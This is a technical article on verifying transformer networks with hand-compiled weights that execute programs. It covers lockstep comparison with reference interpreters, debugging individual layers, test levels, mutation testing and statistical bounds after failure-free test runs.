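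The network then counts from 0 to 7 over and over and never reaches 9. The interpreter returns 9, but the network never returns an answer, so the tester needs a step limit to end the run. After 1,000 forward passes, about ten seconds on Turkcan's graphics card, a tester who compares only final answers knows only that the program has not finished. The fault could be in the increment, the subtraction, the jump or the halt.

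A lockstep comparison stops at step 9, the third increment, where column 32 holds 8 in the interpreter and 0 in the network. Both paths still have a program counter of 97 and −2 in column 34. Later differences would be harder to interpret because by then the inputs differ too. At step 15, the faulty network subtracts 9 from 1 and gets −16 instead of −8, while the interpreter subtracts 9 from 9.

### What to compare, and how often

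The same fault can also leave the final answer unchanged. Suppose a program increments a counter from 5 until its lowest three bits are all zero, then resets the counter to 0 for its next task. The correct counter stops at 8 (1000 in binary), and the faulty one stops at 0. Both values end in three zero bits, so both loops end after three increments. The reset then makes the two memories identical. Even a comparison of the whole final state would miss the fault, but a lockstep comparison would catch it at the third increment.

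A tester can also examine the values that one layer passes to the next within a step. The three options take different amounts of work and miss different errors.

| What the tester compares | Cost beyond running both paths | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Almost none | Wrong values that the program overwrites or never uses |
| Memory and program counter after each step | Copying and decoding the state after every pass | Errors that remain in scratch space or that rounding removes |
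| Values inside each step | Saving the output of all eight layers and working out what each should be | Mistakes in the design from which the tester derives the expected values |

Lockstep comparison takes little more computation than checking the final answer, because the network has to execute every instruction anyway. The data values and program counter amount to only 522 digits, and the whole table has 158,720 entries, or about 0.6 megabytes at four bytes each. Saving the table after every layer takes about 5 megabytes per instruction. The greater difficulty is that the interpreter has no counterpart for most of these values, such as the operand registers set up for a shared subtraction. The tester must work out their expected contents from the network's design, which makes the check less independent. It is therefore best to examine the layers within a step only after lockstep comparison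 has shown that step to be faulty.

A difference sometimes appears at a later step than the one that caused it. For example, Layer 1 clears old instruction digits from scratch space before copying in new ones. If it missed some, they might do no harm until a later instruction used them, and the lockstep comparison would stop at that later instruction.

For very long runs, a tester might save the state of both paths every thousand steps and use a binary search to find where they first differ. This works only if a difference persists once it appears. For example, a counter that is wrong only until the program resets it would look correct at almost every checkpoint.

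*threshold-computers* includes full lockstep tests and, for one very long run, a check that takes less computation. Its smallest machine, whose only instruction is SUBLEQ, runs several short programs while a test compares the machine's full state with that of a reference emulator after every instruction. A version with input and output runs a program that prints the machine's own weight file. Printing all 95,306 bytes takes 359,743 passes, and the test compares each byte with the expected one as it appears. An error in the output would stop the run early, but the test would not detect a wrong internal value that never affected the output.

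### Why Loom's results can match exactly

Engineers who compare ordinary trained models usually need a tolerance, but Loom's memory should match the interpreter's exactly. One reason is that Loom's subtraction works with small whole numbers once layer 3 has rounded the operands. A computer can add such numbers in any order without rounding error.

Attention is less exact because it always mixes in a little from the wrong columns. Turkcan limits this by multiplying every score by 10, a factor called the sharpness. A column whose address is off by one bit scores 2 points lower than the right one before this multiplication, so it gets e^−20 of the right column's share.

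At most ten columns differ from the right address in one bit, and columns with more differences receive far smaller shares. All the wrong columns together get about 10e^−20, or 0.00000002, of the right column's share. Any two digits differ by at most 2, so the copied digit is off by at most about 0.00000004. That is less than the spacing between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1.

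Giannou and colleagues prove that such reading errors can be made arbitrarily small by raising the sharpness. Their general guarantee would require a sharpness above 20 for a table of 1,024 columns. This bound is cautious, partly because it assumes that the right column scores only 1 point higher than the others, when the actual gap is always at least 2. For Loom, the direct calculation shows that a sharpness of 10 is enough.

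### A tie between two columns

Layer 1 makes the half-strength copy when it fetches an instruction because of how it scores pairs of columns. For each column, it adds the ten program-counter digits to the ten digits of the column's address. It then scores two columns by multiplying their sums digit by digit and adding the products.

Let p be the address in the program counter, written as ten digits of −1 and +1. Column 0 holds the program counter, and Turkcan sets its own address digits to zero, so its sum is p. An instruction column holds no program counter, so its sum is simply its own address. For the column that the counter points to, this is also p. Column 0 therefore scores p · p = 10 both against itself and against the instruction it needs. The instruction's share is

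e^100 / (e^100 + e^100 + much smaller terms) ≈ 1/2.

Column 0 has no instruction of its own, so each copied digit arrives as −0.5 or +0.5. The feedforward part multiplies the digit by 4 before the ReLU and by 0.5 afterwards, which restores it to −1 or +1.

The zeros in column 0 are necessary. If column 0 instead held the usual code for address zero, ten digits of −1, it would score 32 against itself and only 16 against column 96 when the program counter is at 96. Nearly all the attention would stay on column 0, and the network would fetch nothing.

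The scores are the same in both directions, so the instruction column also receives a half-strength mixture. The design by Giannou and colleagues has the same tie, and its feedforward part discards this copy using a marker that separates scratch columns from the rest. A tester who looks inside a step should expect these half-strength values after the attention part and not report them as errors.

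Turkcan's version for a programmable chip replaces the exponentials with a direct rule. It finds the two highest-scoring columns, splits the attention equally between them if their scores are less than 1 apart, and otherwise gives it all to the higher-scoring one. The rule matched ordinary attention exactly across the test suite, but the two could still differ outside it. If a FIND operation searches for a value that occurs several times, ordinary attention spreads over all the tied columns, while the chip uses only two of them.

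### How rounding hides drift

Small errors would build up over thousands of passes if nothing removed them. Giannou and colleagues give a formula that pushes a slightly wrong digit b back to its proper value:

b′ = [R(b + 1 − ε) − R(b + ε) + R(b − ε) − R(b − 1 + ε)] / (1 − 2ε) − 1,

where R is ReLU and ε is the largest error that the formula can fully correct. With ε = 0.1, a digit of 0.95 becomes exactly 1. A digit of 0.8 lies outside the margin and becomes 0.875, which is closer to 1 but still wrong. A digit of 0.4 becomes 0.375 and moves further away. Loom uses six ReLU units per digit instead of four, and layer 8 has the same margin of 0.1. Layer 3 rounds the operands separately because, according to Turkcan, reading them with three sets of attention scores causes more drift than the simpler SUBLEQ design does.

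This rounding makes exact comparison possible, but it hides how close the network is to failing. Suppose a software change raises the largest error before layer 8 from 0.01 to 0.09. Layer 8 still returns exact digits, and every lockstep comparison passes. If the error then rises to 0.11, it exceeds the margin, and wrong digits can enter the next instruction.

*threshold-computers* measures this kind of sudden failure. In one of its processors, every neuron gives the right output as long as the error in its input stays below 0.5. When the project added random noise to these inputs, the results remained exact up to a standard deviation of about 0.10 and began to fail near 0.15. At 0.10, an error of 0.5 or more in the harmful direction is five standard deviations out and happens about once in 3.5 million draws. At 0.15 it happens about once in 2,300 draws, which is often enough to cause failures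 because one instruction involves many neurons.

A tester can watch for drift by recording how far each digit is from the nearer of −1 and +1 just before layers 3 and 8 round it. A warning at 0.05 would leave half the margin. The decoder should also reject any digit that is not exactly −1 or +1 after layer 8. A decoder that checked only the sign would turn 0.02 into a 1 and hide a serious error.

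### One program on four engines

The developer AbdelStark built lockstep comparison into *llm-provable-computer*, another transformer computer based on Percepta's ideas. The project's main repository is now called *provable-transformer-vm*. The computer runs programs written in a small assembly language. A program's state consists of memory, a program counter, a stack pointer, some flags and an accumulator, the register that receives most results.

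The same program can run on four engines:

- a transformer runtime written for the project
- a native interpreter, which executes the instructions directly
- Burn, a library for neural-network calculations, using the same compiled weights
- Tract, which runs a version exported to ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks

One command compares the transformer with the interpreter after every instruction, and another compares all four engines. Both stop at the first difference. A separate command for the transformer and the ONNX version writes the number of the first mismatching step and a reason to a file. These checks are fast for small programs. The transformer takes about 10 milliseconds to run all 103 steps of a Fibonacci example, roughly as long as Loom needs for one instruction. The project also runs a lockstep check before it produces a cryptographic proof of a run.

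The transformer and the interpreter handle memory differently, which makes the comparison more useful. The transformer keeps every value the program has written to an address, together with the step number, and uses attention to find the latest one. If it selected an older value by mistake, the interpreter would be unlikely to make the same error.

Three of the four engines depend on the same compiled weights, although AbdelStark describes all four as independent. If those three agree with each other but differ from the interpreter, their results are not three independent pieces of evidence against it. If only the ONNX version differs, the likely cause is the export or Tract. If only the project's own transformer runtime differs, its special code for searching memory is a good place to start looking. None of these comparisons can reveal a jump label that the shared parser resolved to the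 wrong address.

### Deciding what is wrong

When a lockstep comparison stops, the tester has the last state on which both paths agreed and the instruction that made them differ. The tester then carries out that instruction by hand from its definition, without consulting either program.

In the counting example, adding one to 7 should give 8, so the network is wrong. After layer 2 the operands are correctly 7 and −1, but after layer 4 the result is 0, so the error occurs between those layers. The designer can then examine the subtraction formula and find the incorrect condition. The formula gives a wrong result whenever the lowest four bits of the operands differ by exactly −8, which happens for one pair in 32. After the designer corrects it, the tester should repeat the failing increment and also try 1 − 9, which has the same difference.

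Sometimes the network matches the definition and the interpreter is wrong. For example, an interpreter written in Python that doesn't cut results to eight bits would add one to 127 and get 128 instead of −128.

If the network's digits are correct but the decoded integer is wrong, the error is probably in the decoder. The tester can check this by reading the raw digits by hand. Encoding and decoding all 256 eight-bit values is a useful test, but it will miss a mistake that the encoder and decoder share, so the test should also include a few digit patterns that a person has worked out separately.

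A transformer and an interpreter may disagree because the definition they implement has more than one reasonable reading. For example, AbdelStark defines the comparison instruction, CMP, with two formulas. The first subtracts a number from the accumulator, and the second turns on the carry flag if the accumulator is less than that number. Suppose the accumulator holds 5 and the number is 3. The flag stays off if the second formula uses the original value, 5, but turns on if it uses the new value, 2.

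Loom's HALT instruction has a similar gap. Its definition sets the program counter to zero, but Turkcan describes the network as doing this by jumping to the instruction's third address, which has to be zero. If that address were 50, an interpreter built from the definition would stop, but the network would jump to column 50. In cases like these, the designer has to clarify the definition before anyone can say whether the interpreter or the network needs changing.

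If the network is at fault and the repair will take time, the tester can copy the interpreter's state into the network's table and continue from the next instruction. One run can then reveal several separate faults, because the first wrong value no longer affects later steps.

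## Organising the tests by level

A lockstep comparison can find a faulty step only if the test program includes that step, so the tester needs programs that exercise the whole network. Turkcan divides Loom's 111 tests into three levels: 42 test single operations, 19 test whether attention heads interfere with each other when they write to memory, and 50 run compiled C programs.

### Single operations

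A test of a single operation puts a few values in memory, runs one instruction and checks the result. Loom's 42 tests cover all 22 operations. The arithmetic tests use positive and negative numbers, zero, boundary values and sums that overflow. Conditional branches run with the condition true and with it false. Tests of pointer operations use only valid pointers, because the instruction set doesn't define what happens with invalid ones. A few tests run short countdown loops made of SUBLEQ instructions.

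These tests are good at catching a wrong weight in the part of layer 2 that prepares the operands for one operation. INC, which adds one, needs a single ReLU unit there, while ADD needs 32 and MULACC, the multiplication step, needs 40. Loom averages fewer than two tests per operation, which is enough for INC but probably too few to exercise everything in MULACC.

A failure at this level shows which operation failed and on which values. The pattern of failures can also suggest which layer is at fault. All 22 operations pass through the subtraction in layer 4, so a fault there will often affect several of them. If only the right shift fails, its units in layer 2 are the likely cause. If the stored result is correct but the program counter is wrong, layers 6 and 7 are the ones to check.

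Some operations have so few inputs that all of them can be tested, as Turkcan did for the subtraction formula. *threshold-computers* tests some circuits on every input and others on a sample. The project has 18 standard variants, with different data widths and memory sizes, and runs 13,900 to 15,900 circuit tests on each. The tests cover every input combination for basic logic gates and all 256 bytes for circuits such as the parity check, but an 8-bit arithmetic circuit is tested on only about 50 of its 65,536 possible input pairs.

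Charles Norton, the project's author, considers the full sweep unnecessary for these circuits because they are built gate by gate. This is a weak reason, since a correct gate can still receive the wrong input. Norton does run the full sweep on two other machines in the project, the SUBLEQ machine and an 8-bit processor built as a stack of weight matrices. He tests the processor on all 65,536 pairs for each of ten operations. At this level, the suite tests the standard variants' memory circuits the least. It checks only that their weight tables have the right shapes, so a fault in reading or writing memory would appear only when a program runs.

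WebAssembly has the most established suite of this sort. The maintainers of the standard publish it for their reference interpreter, and other implementations can run it too. The copy hosted by Chromium contains 73 test files. Many cover a single data type or operation, such as 32-bit integers or comparisons of floating-point numbers. The tests include the expected results, so an implementation can be checked without running a second one for comparison.

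### When heads interfere

An ordinary interpreter executes only the code for the current instruction, but a transformer runs every attention head on every pass. Loom's layer 3 has one head for LOAD, which reads memory through a pointer, and another for FIND, which searches memory for a value. Both heads write to the same operand register.

Turkcan gives each head its own buffer in scratch space, with ten digits for LOAD's address and eight for FIND's search value. Layer 2 fills a buffer only when the instruction needs it. If the two operations shared one buffer, the result could be wrong even when each head worked correctly.

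Suppose an instruction loads the number in memory slot 5, which is column 37. Layer 2 writes 37 into the shared buffer. LOAD's head finds column 37 and copies its contents, 3, into the operand register. FIND's head searches for the same 37 as a value. If slot 12 contains 37, this head copies the number 12 into the same register. In binary, 3 is 00000011 and 12 is 00001100. If the heads write with equal strength, their contributions agree in the top four digits and cancel in the bottom four, so rounding can't recover the 3.

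A single-operation test of LOAD also runs both heads, but it might miss the error, which depends on a number in a slot that the instruction doesn't use. The tester should therefore repeat the operation with different values in the rest of memory. Norton similarly tests the matrix version of the 8-bit processor by running one instruction from each of 2,000 states with random values in the registers, flags and memory.

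Loom's 19 tests at this level concentrate on layer 5, where two heads write to memory. One writes the result to the instruction's second address, b. The other writes to the third address, c, for SWAP, which exchanges two numbers in one step and so has to write to both addresses. For every other operation, layer 2 clears the data that this second head would write, which leaves column c unchanged. If the clearing failed, a MOV instruction might copy the right number to its destination but damage the original, and a test that checked only the destination would still pass.

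Turkcan tests SWAP on neighbouring slots, on distant slots, on a slot and itself, and twice on the same two slots. When a slot swaps with itself, both heads write to the same column, and their contributions might add up. Swapping twice should restore the original memory, so the tester doesn't have to work out the expected result. But this test would also pass if SWAP did nothing, so the suite needs a single swap too.

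Attention compares the binary digits of slot addresses, so a head might confuse two distant slots more easily than two neighbours if the distant slots' addresses differ in fewer digits. Columns 39 and 40 differ in four digits, while columns 40 and 56 differ in only one, so swapping 40 and 56 is a harder test than swapping 39 and 40.

A failure at this level points to a few heads and the units that fill or clear their buffers. The tester can narrow it down by setting one head's output to zero. If LOAD gives the right result with FIND's head off, the two are interfering with each other.

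Ordinary engines for trained networks can have a similar problem because they reuse temporary memory. *test-onnx-boundary.R* (2026), a test file for software that runs networks from the R language, lists this problem as one of four classes of bug. Its tests for this class run the same network repeatedly, since data left over from one run could affect the next. The file also has its own levels, which start with single operations and move on to graphs of three to five operations.

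### Pairs of operations

In Loom, one instruction can also affect the next through values it leaves in scratch space. The 22 operations form 22 × 22 = 484 ordered pairs. Even if each of the 19 tests covered a different pair, they would cover less than 4% of them. The compiled programs contain more pairs, but a compiler tends to repeat the same short sequences.

One generated program can cover almost all pairs of consecutive operations. HALT ends the run, so the 22 pairs that begin with it never occur. The other 21 operations form 441 pairs, counting each operation followed by itself, and a chain of 442 instructions can cover each pair exactly once. The chain fits in Loom's 928 instruction slots and takes about four and a half seconds to run on Turkcan's graphics card. Adding HALT to the end covers one more pair, and 20 very short programs cover the rest.

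The generator must put the next operation wherever each jump lands, keep every pointer valid, and make sure FIND's search value occurs exactly once. A lockstep comparison then stops at the first pair that goes wrong. One chain tests each pair with only one set of numbers, so several chains are worth generating.

One program in *threshold-computers* shows why pairs need their own tests. In its standard processors, only ADD, SUB, MUL and CMP change the flags that conditional jumps depend on, and the program checks that logic operations and shifts leave those flags unchanged. A shift that changed a flag by mistake could still return the right number and pass a test of its result. The error would matter only when the shift came between a comparison and a conditional jump.

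The WebAssembly suite has many tests of this type. Debian's *memory_redundancy.wast*, a copy of one of its files, checks that an engine doesn't skip a memory access that only looks unnecessary. In WebKit's *memory_redundancy.wast*, which is the same file converted for WebKit's browser engine, one test works as follows:

1. Set the memory to zero.
2. Read the four-byte number at address 8, which is 0.
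3. Write a four-byte number at address 5. It occupies addresses 5 to 8, and its last byte is 128.
4. Read address 8 again, which now gives 128.
5. Add the two numbers and expect 128.

An engine would return 0 if it reused the first reading because nothing had written directly to address 8. Both reads and the write would each pass if tested separately.

A test in Debian's *int_exprs.wast* combines addition with comparison by evaluating x + 1 < y + 1, where x is the largest signed 32-bit integer and y is 0. Adding one to x wraps to the most negative integer, so the comparison is true. An engine that simplified the expression to x < y would wrongly return false.

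Another file in the Chromium copy tests an operation called nop, which does nothing. It places nop at the beginning, in the middle and at the end of a function, then in all these positions at once, and repeats this inside other constructs. Loom has no such operation, but copying a slot onto itself should have the same effect. A tester could insert this instruction between those of a working program, adjust the jump addresses, and check that the answer stays the same.

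### Whole programs

Loom's 50 compiled programs include ones that compute Fibonacci numbers, find the minimum of an array, and run nested conditions and loops of up to 1,000 instructions. They test the compiler together with the network, and they run long enough for small errors to build up. But they leave a lot untested, because they contain only the instructions that the compiler produces.

When a lockstep comparison traces a wrong answer to one instruction, the tester can turn that instruction into a new single-operation test. If both paths give the same wrong answer, the compiler is a likely cause.

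Comparisons between two numbers are a good place to look for compiler errors in Loom. Loom's CMP operation tests only whether a single number is negative, so the compiler must build a comparison such as a < b from several instructions. If the compiled code used only the sign of a − b, it would treat 100 as less than −100, because 100 − (−100) is 200, which wraps round to −56 in eight bits.

Some of Turkcan's programs store a number at a variable position in an array and load it back. These programs can return the right number even if they stored it in the wrong place. LOAD and STORE both turn a slot number into a column number by adding 32, so if both added 33 instead, the number would still come back intact. To catch the error, the tester has to compare the whole memory with the interpreter's or read the expected column directly.

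*threshold-computers* runs ten assembled programs on its standard processors, including a bubble sort and a program that rewrites one of its own jumps. Two of them compare MUL with repeated addition and DIV with repeated subtraction. This is an easy way to get an expected answer, but a mistake in how the processor adds could affect both multiplication and repeated addition.

All ten programs come from the project's own assembler. The project's RISC-V processor gets a more independent check, because RISC-V is a public instruction set and existing compilers can produce programs for it. After running eight programs in lockstep, the test suite uses unmodified clang, a standard C compiler, to compile a program that calculates a greatest common divisor and Fibonacci numbers and sorts a list. The network executes about 300 instructions, and the suite compares the returned value with one calculated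 natively on the host computer, so the expected value depends on neither the network nor the project's reference processor. The eight lockstep programs are still important, because a single result from a short program can't test much of a processor.

### When the instruction set grows

*WASM Interpreter Transformer* describes a network that has compiled weights and runs a small subset of WebAssembly. An earlier version had 19 operations and passed 50 test programs. The developer then added loops and file operations, and the suite grew to 115 tests in 24 categories. Every test passes. The published table has only 12 rows, and their counts add up to 112. Generating such a table from the test results is safer than updating it by hand.

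The table groups tests by feature instead of level. Eleven tests cover loops on their own, and 17 combine them with arithmetic, variables and memory, or files. This is a sensible balance, because a new feature can interact with every existing one. Adding a 23rd operation to Loom would require a few single-operation tests but would create 45 new ordered pairs of operations.

Some operations in the table seem to have too few tests. For example, it lists 16 tests for six comparison operations, such as "less than" and "not equal". Trying each operation with a smaller, an equal and a larger first number already takes 18 comparisons, so the 16 tests can cover them all only if some programs make more than one comparison.

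### Making failures easy to trace

A suite with thousands of tests has to show what failed and where. WebKit's converted copy of the standard's tests keeps the original file name and line number beside each expected result, so each failure can be traced to a line in the original.

Counting failures by file also helps. *tinywasm 0.9.0*, a small WebAssembly interpreter, includes a record of its results on the official test suite. Version 0.3.0 passed 26,722 tests and failed 1,161. It failed 109 of the 117 tests in the file for copying and filling blocks of memory, but passed every test in the files for basic branches and function calls. This pattern suggests a missing feature more than scattered mistakes.

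Failures are harder to interpret when tests share memory. In the official WebAssembly format, each test starts with whatever state the previous one left, so one wrong write can cause several later failures. *WebAssembly Test Suite*, a copy modified for the Wasm2Glulx compiler, turns each check into a separate test that runs the set-up commands before it but not the earlier checks. The developer had to adapt some tests in which one check changed state that later checks needed. For Loom, it is easier to load a fresh table before each test and keep the long chains of instructions for tests meant to find leftover state.

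### Building a suite

The tester can start with a table of single operations, working out each expected result from the definition. These rows would suit Loom:

| Operation | Starting values | Expected result | A mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADD | 127 and 1 | −128 | The sum stops at 127 |
| SHR (shift right) | −1 | −1 | A zero enters the sign bit and gives 127 |
| CMP (jump if negative) | 0 | No jump | The jump also happens at zero |
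| CMOV (copy if negative) | 0, with 7 as the replacement | 0 | The operation treats zero as negative |
| MULACC | −128 and 5 | 5 | The operation shifts but doesn't add |
| STORE | 9, with pointer 63 | Slot 63 contains 9 | The last slot gets the wrong address |

Each test should also check the program counter and confirm that the rest of memory hasn't changed. Operations with more ReLU units of their own need more rows.

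A second table lists what operations share and how they might interfere with each other. The designer's layout of the network is the best guide to what the table should include.

| What the operations share | Test |
|---|---|
| The operand register that LOAD and FIND write to | LOAD through pointer 5 while another slot contains 37 |
| The two heads that write to memory | SWAP columns 40 and 56, then SWAP column 40 with itself |
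| The head that only SWAP needs | MOV a number, then check that the original is still there |
| Scratch space | The chain of 442 instructions |
| Two ways of addressing memory | STORE through pointer 8, then read column 40 directly |

The third part consists of programs whose answers are known without running either path. For example, the greatest common divisor of 84 and 36 is 12, and the 11th Fibonacci number is 89. The 12th is 144, so the expected result in signed eight-bit arithmetic is −112. A few programs should run for thousands of steps.

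The tests are best stored as plain data, with a small piece of code that loads them into each path. Browser developers do something similar with the official WebAssembly tests. According to *Wasm Spec Tests*, a guide in the Firefox source code, the browser's engine can't run the original files directly, so a tool converts them to JavaScript.

The tester then runs the same suite on every path, starting with single operations, because a broken ADD makes most program failures uninformative. Turkcan ran all 111 tests on the standard engine, the leaner engine and the interpreter. The paper names only one test on the programmable chip itself, an increment from 5 to 6. The chip takes about 0.3 seconds per instruction, so 50 programs of up to 1,000 instructions each could take just over four hours, which is slow but could be done overnight. The same programs would take less than nine minutes on the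 graphics card.

The suite should also run again after every export. Loom's optimised version simplifies the network's graph and merges two matrix multiplications in each attention head, and either change could introduce an error. The three table sizes have different weights, so each needs its own run. Norton's circuit tests use the weight files that people download. Running them on all 18 variants takes about two minutes, while rebuilding the files takes about 50.

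A report of the results should count skipped tests as well as failures, because a run that skipped tests could otherwise look as successful as a complete one. For example, *test-onnx-boundary.R* skips its comparisons between processor and graphics card when the computer has no suitable card.

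## Choosing inputs and working out what a clean pass is worth

Loom passes all 111 of its tests, but Turkcan chose them by hand. How much a clean pass implies about untested inputs depends on how the tester chose the tested ones. The four main options are to run every input in a limited set, pick boundary values, draw inputs at random, or have a solver search for an input that fails. Loom's subtraction circuit is small enough to compare all four on.

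### Every pair of eight-bit numbers

Layer 4 works out each bit of a − b from D, the difference between the operands when only that bit and the lower ones count. With R for ReLU and P for the bit's place value, Turkcan's full formula is

r = 2[R(D + P + 1) − R(D + P) + R(−D) − R(−D − 1) + R(D − P + 1) − R(D − P)] − 3.

The six R terms, or thresholds, form three pairs. One pair counts 1 when D ≥ −P, another when D ≤ −1, and the third when D ≥ P.

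The proof is short. The part of each operand that counts lies between 0 and 2P − 1, so D lies between −(2P − 1) and 2P − 1. The conditions divide this range into four intervals:

| D | Conditions that hold | r |
|---|---|---|
| −(2P − 1) to −P − 1 | D ≤ −1 | −1 |
| −P to −1 | D ≥ −P and D ≤ −1 | +1 |
| 0 to P − 1 | D ≥ −P | −1 |
| P to 2P − 1 | D ≥ −P and D ≥ P | +1 |

These values are correct. If D is negative, the subtraction borrows 2P from the next bit up. After any borrowing, the result bit is 1 if the number is at least P and 0 otherwise. Adding 2P moves the first interval to 1 through P − 1, where the bit is 0, and the second to P through 2P − 1, where the bit is 1.

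The proof holds for numbers of any width. Turkcan also checked all 65,536 pairs of eight-bit numbers. Such a check is useful even with a proof, because running the finished layer on every pair would expose a mistake in turning the formula into weights.

Running SUB through the whole network on every pair would take about 11 minutes on Turkcan's graphics card, or five and a half hours on the programmable chip. With 16-bit numbers there are 4.3 billion pairs, and testing them all would take 16 months if each pass still took 10 milliseconds. *threshold-computers* therefore tests wider arithmetic only on selected values, such as the largest numbers, alternating bit patterns and values that cause a carry from one byte into the next.

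Checking every pair of operand values still leaves the rest of memory fixed, and Loom's 64 data slots have 2^512 possible contents. A claim of correctness should therefore state its bounded domain, the finite set of inputs it covers, such as SUB on columns 40 and 41, for all values, with every other slot at zero.

### Finding a missing threshold pair

Suppose the designer leaves out the last two R terms for the top bit, where P is 128. The formula then gives −1 instead of +1 whenever D is 128 or more. There are 128 pairs of operands with D = 128, 127 pairs with D = 129, and so on down to one pair with D = 255. That makes 8,256 wrong results, or 12.6% of all pairs.

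In signed numbers, the fault appears when subtracting zero or a positive number from a negative number gives a result that fits in eight bits. For example, −1 − 0 becomes 127. Loom moves a number by subtracting zero from it, so a single MOV of −1 would reveal the fault. INC would never reveal it, because INC subtracts −1, whose bits are all ones, so D is never positive.

Random tests find this fault quickly. If a fault affects a share p of the pairs, n random tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The table shows how many tests are needed for a 95% chance of finding each fault.

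| Fault | Pairs affected | Random tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| The last threshold pair is missing for the top bit | 8,256 | 23 |
| Bit 3 uses D > −8 instead of D ≥ −8 | 2,048 | 95 |
| The top bit uses D > 128 instead of D ≥ 128 | 128 | about 1,530 |
| The result is wrong for a single pair | 1 | about 196,000 |

If a fault affects only one pair, random testing still misses it 5% of the time after three times as many runs as trying every pair would take, because random draws repeat some pairs. When a tester can run every input, sampling is useful only as a quick first check.

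Testing boundary values takes even fewer runs. The numbers −128, −1, 0, 1 and 127 form 25 ordered pairs, and four of these reveal the missing threshold pair. But all 25 miss the faulty condition D > −8, which made the counting program loop forever. These five numbers are boundaries of the number range, but the circuit also has a boundary at each threshold. The pair 0 and 8 lies on one of those and reveals the faulty condition.

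A solver searches for a failing input by analyzing the formula. The tester writes the circuit and the definition of subtraction as logical constraints, and the solver looks for a pair of inputs on which they differ. For the circuit with the missing thresholds, it might return −1 and 0. A solver can find a fault that affects only one pair without trying all the others. If it finds that the circuit and the definition differ on no pair, that result is a proof that they agree. However, the tester has to translate the circuit correctly, and a solver that easily handles one layer of whole-number arithmetic may never finish on a full transformer with exponentials.

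Solvers are also slower per test. *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) compares random tests that take one unit of time with systematic tests that take c units. Above a certain value of c, random testing does better on average, both at reaching a given level of confidence and at finding errors within a time limit. If a solver took a minute to find a failing pair, Loom could run 6,000 random tests in that time. Those tests would almost certainly find the first three faults in the table, but they would miss the fault on a single pair 91% of the time.

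| Way of choosing inputs | When it is affordable | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | One operation on one or two eight-bit numbers | Effects of anything held fixed |
| Boundary values | Almost always | Faults at boundaries the tester doesn't know about |
| Random inputs or programs | Whenever a reference can supply the answers | Faults that affect very few inputs |
| Solver | A single layer or a small circuit with exact arithmetic | Differences between the real circuit and its translation |

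### Measuring a suite with planted faults

Removing thresholds on purpose is an example of mutation testing, which measures how well a test suite finds faults. The tester makes many copies of a program, called mutants, and plants one small fault in each. The suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) defines the mutation score in the usual way, as the number of killed mutants divided by the number of mutants that are not equivalent to the original. An equivalent mutant gives the same result as the original on every input, so no test can kill it.

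Loom's subtraction formula has three conditions for each of eight bits. Moving each condition's limit up or down by one produces 48 mutants. One is equivalent to the original because D can only be −1, 0 or 1 for the lowest bit, so changing D ≥ −1 to D ≥ −2 has no effect. The 25 boundary pairs kill 26 of the other 47 mutants, or 55%.

Most of the 21 survivors involve the bits with place values from 4 to 64. In each of the five boundary numbers, these bits are either all zeros or all ones, so the pairs rarely come near the thresholds. For each survivor, a tester can add a pair that exposes it. For bit 3, these pairs are 0 − 8, 0 − 9, 8 − 0 and 7 − 0. Adding 21 such pairs raises the score to 100% with a total of 46 tests. With random pairs, a tester would need about 1,500 for a 95% chance of finding the rarest of these faults, which affects 127 pairs.

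Mutation testing is especially useful for networks because code coverage, the share of a program's code that a test suite runs, is a poor measure of how thoroughly they are tested. One forward pass uses every weight in Loom, so testing a single instruction would already give nearly full coverage. Even for ordinary software, *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) found that tests written to increase coverage were not enough to kill mutants, although about half of the tests written to kill mutants also increased coverage.

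To apply this to the whole network, a tester could change each of Loom's roughly 8,000 non-zero weights in turn. If the 42 single-operation tests take about a second, running them on every mutant takes a little over two hours. The full suite takes up to nine minutes, so 8,000 runs could take 50 days. Testing a random sample of mutants is a reasonable compromise. According to *Where Does the Budget Go?* (2026), random samples often work about as well as more complicated ways of choosing them.

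A high mutation score is useful only if the planted faults resemble real ones. Mutation testing relies on the coupling effect, the assumption that tests which catch simple faults will also catch most complex ones. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), a study of mutation testing at Google, treats mutants as worthwhile targets only if this holds for real faults. It often does, but not always. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) uses an earlier classification of 357 real faults, in which 262 were coupled to ordinary mutants, 63 were not, and 32 needed stronger or new kinds of mutation.

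For Loom, changing one weight simulates a mistyped weight well, but not a designer's misreading of the definition. If the interpreter contains the same misreading, a test suite that detects every single-weight change can still pass the faulty network.

### Zero failures in n tests

When a network passes n random tests, the result sets an upper limit on how often it fails. If the network fails on a share p of inputs, it passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

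p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If all n tests pass, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true failure rate is about 5.8% for 50 tests and 2.7% for 111. If the true rate were higher than the limit, the tests would have found a failure more than 95% of the time. For more than 30 tests, 3/n is a good approximation of the limit. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this approximation to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

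These are weak guarantees. An upper limit of 2.7% on the failure rate still allows more than 1,700 wrong results among all pairs of eight-bit numbers. It takes about three million tests without a failure to show, at this confidence level, that fewer than one input in a million fails.

The calculation also requires the tester to draw every input independently from the same population. Turkcan's 111 tests don't meet this condition, because the three levels of tests don't form one population and Turkcan chose each test for a particular reason. So 2.7% is not a valid limit on Loom's failure rate. A thousand hand-picked subtractions of positive numbers would all miss the deleted threshold pair, although that fault gives wrong results for one input pair in eight. Hand-picked tests can also be better than the formula suggests. The 46 input pairs that kill every threshold mutant rule out those faults,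 while 46 random pairs would probably miss several of them.

*A Theory of Probabilistic Functional Testing* (Bernot, Bouaziz and Le Gall, 1997) makes the same distinction. A clean pass on cases selected by a fixed rule is only as convincing as the rule, whereas one on cases drawn at random supports a numerical limit. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) found that dividing the inputs into groups and testing each group adds little confidence compared with random sampling that ignores the groups.

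Bernot and colleagues allow a tester to make important inputs more likely, as long as every input remains possible. For Loom, a tester could draw half the pairs from the 25 boundary pairs and half from all 65,536. After 3,000 clean tests, the limit for that mixture is 0.1%. Only half the draws come from the full set, so the limit for ordinary random pairs is double that, or 0.2%.

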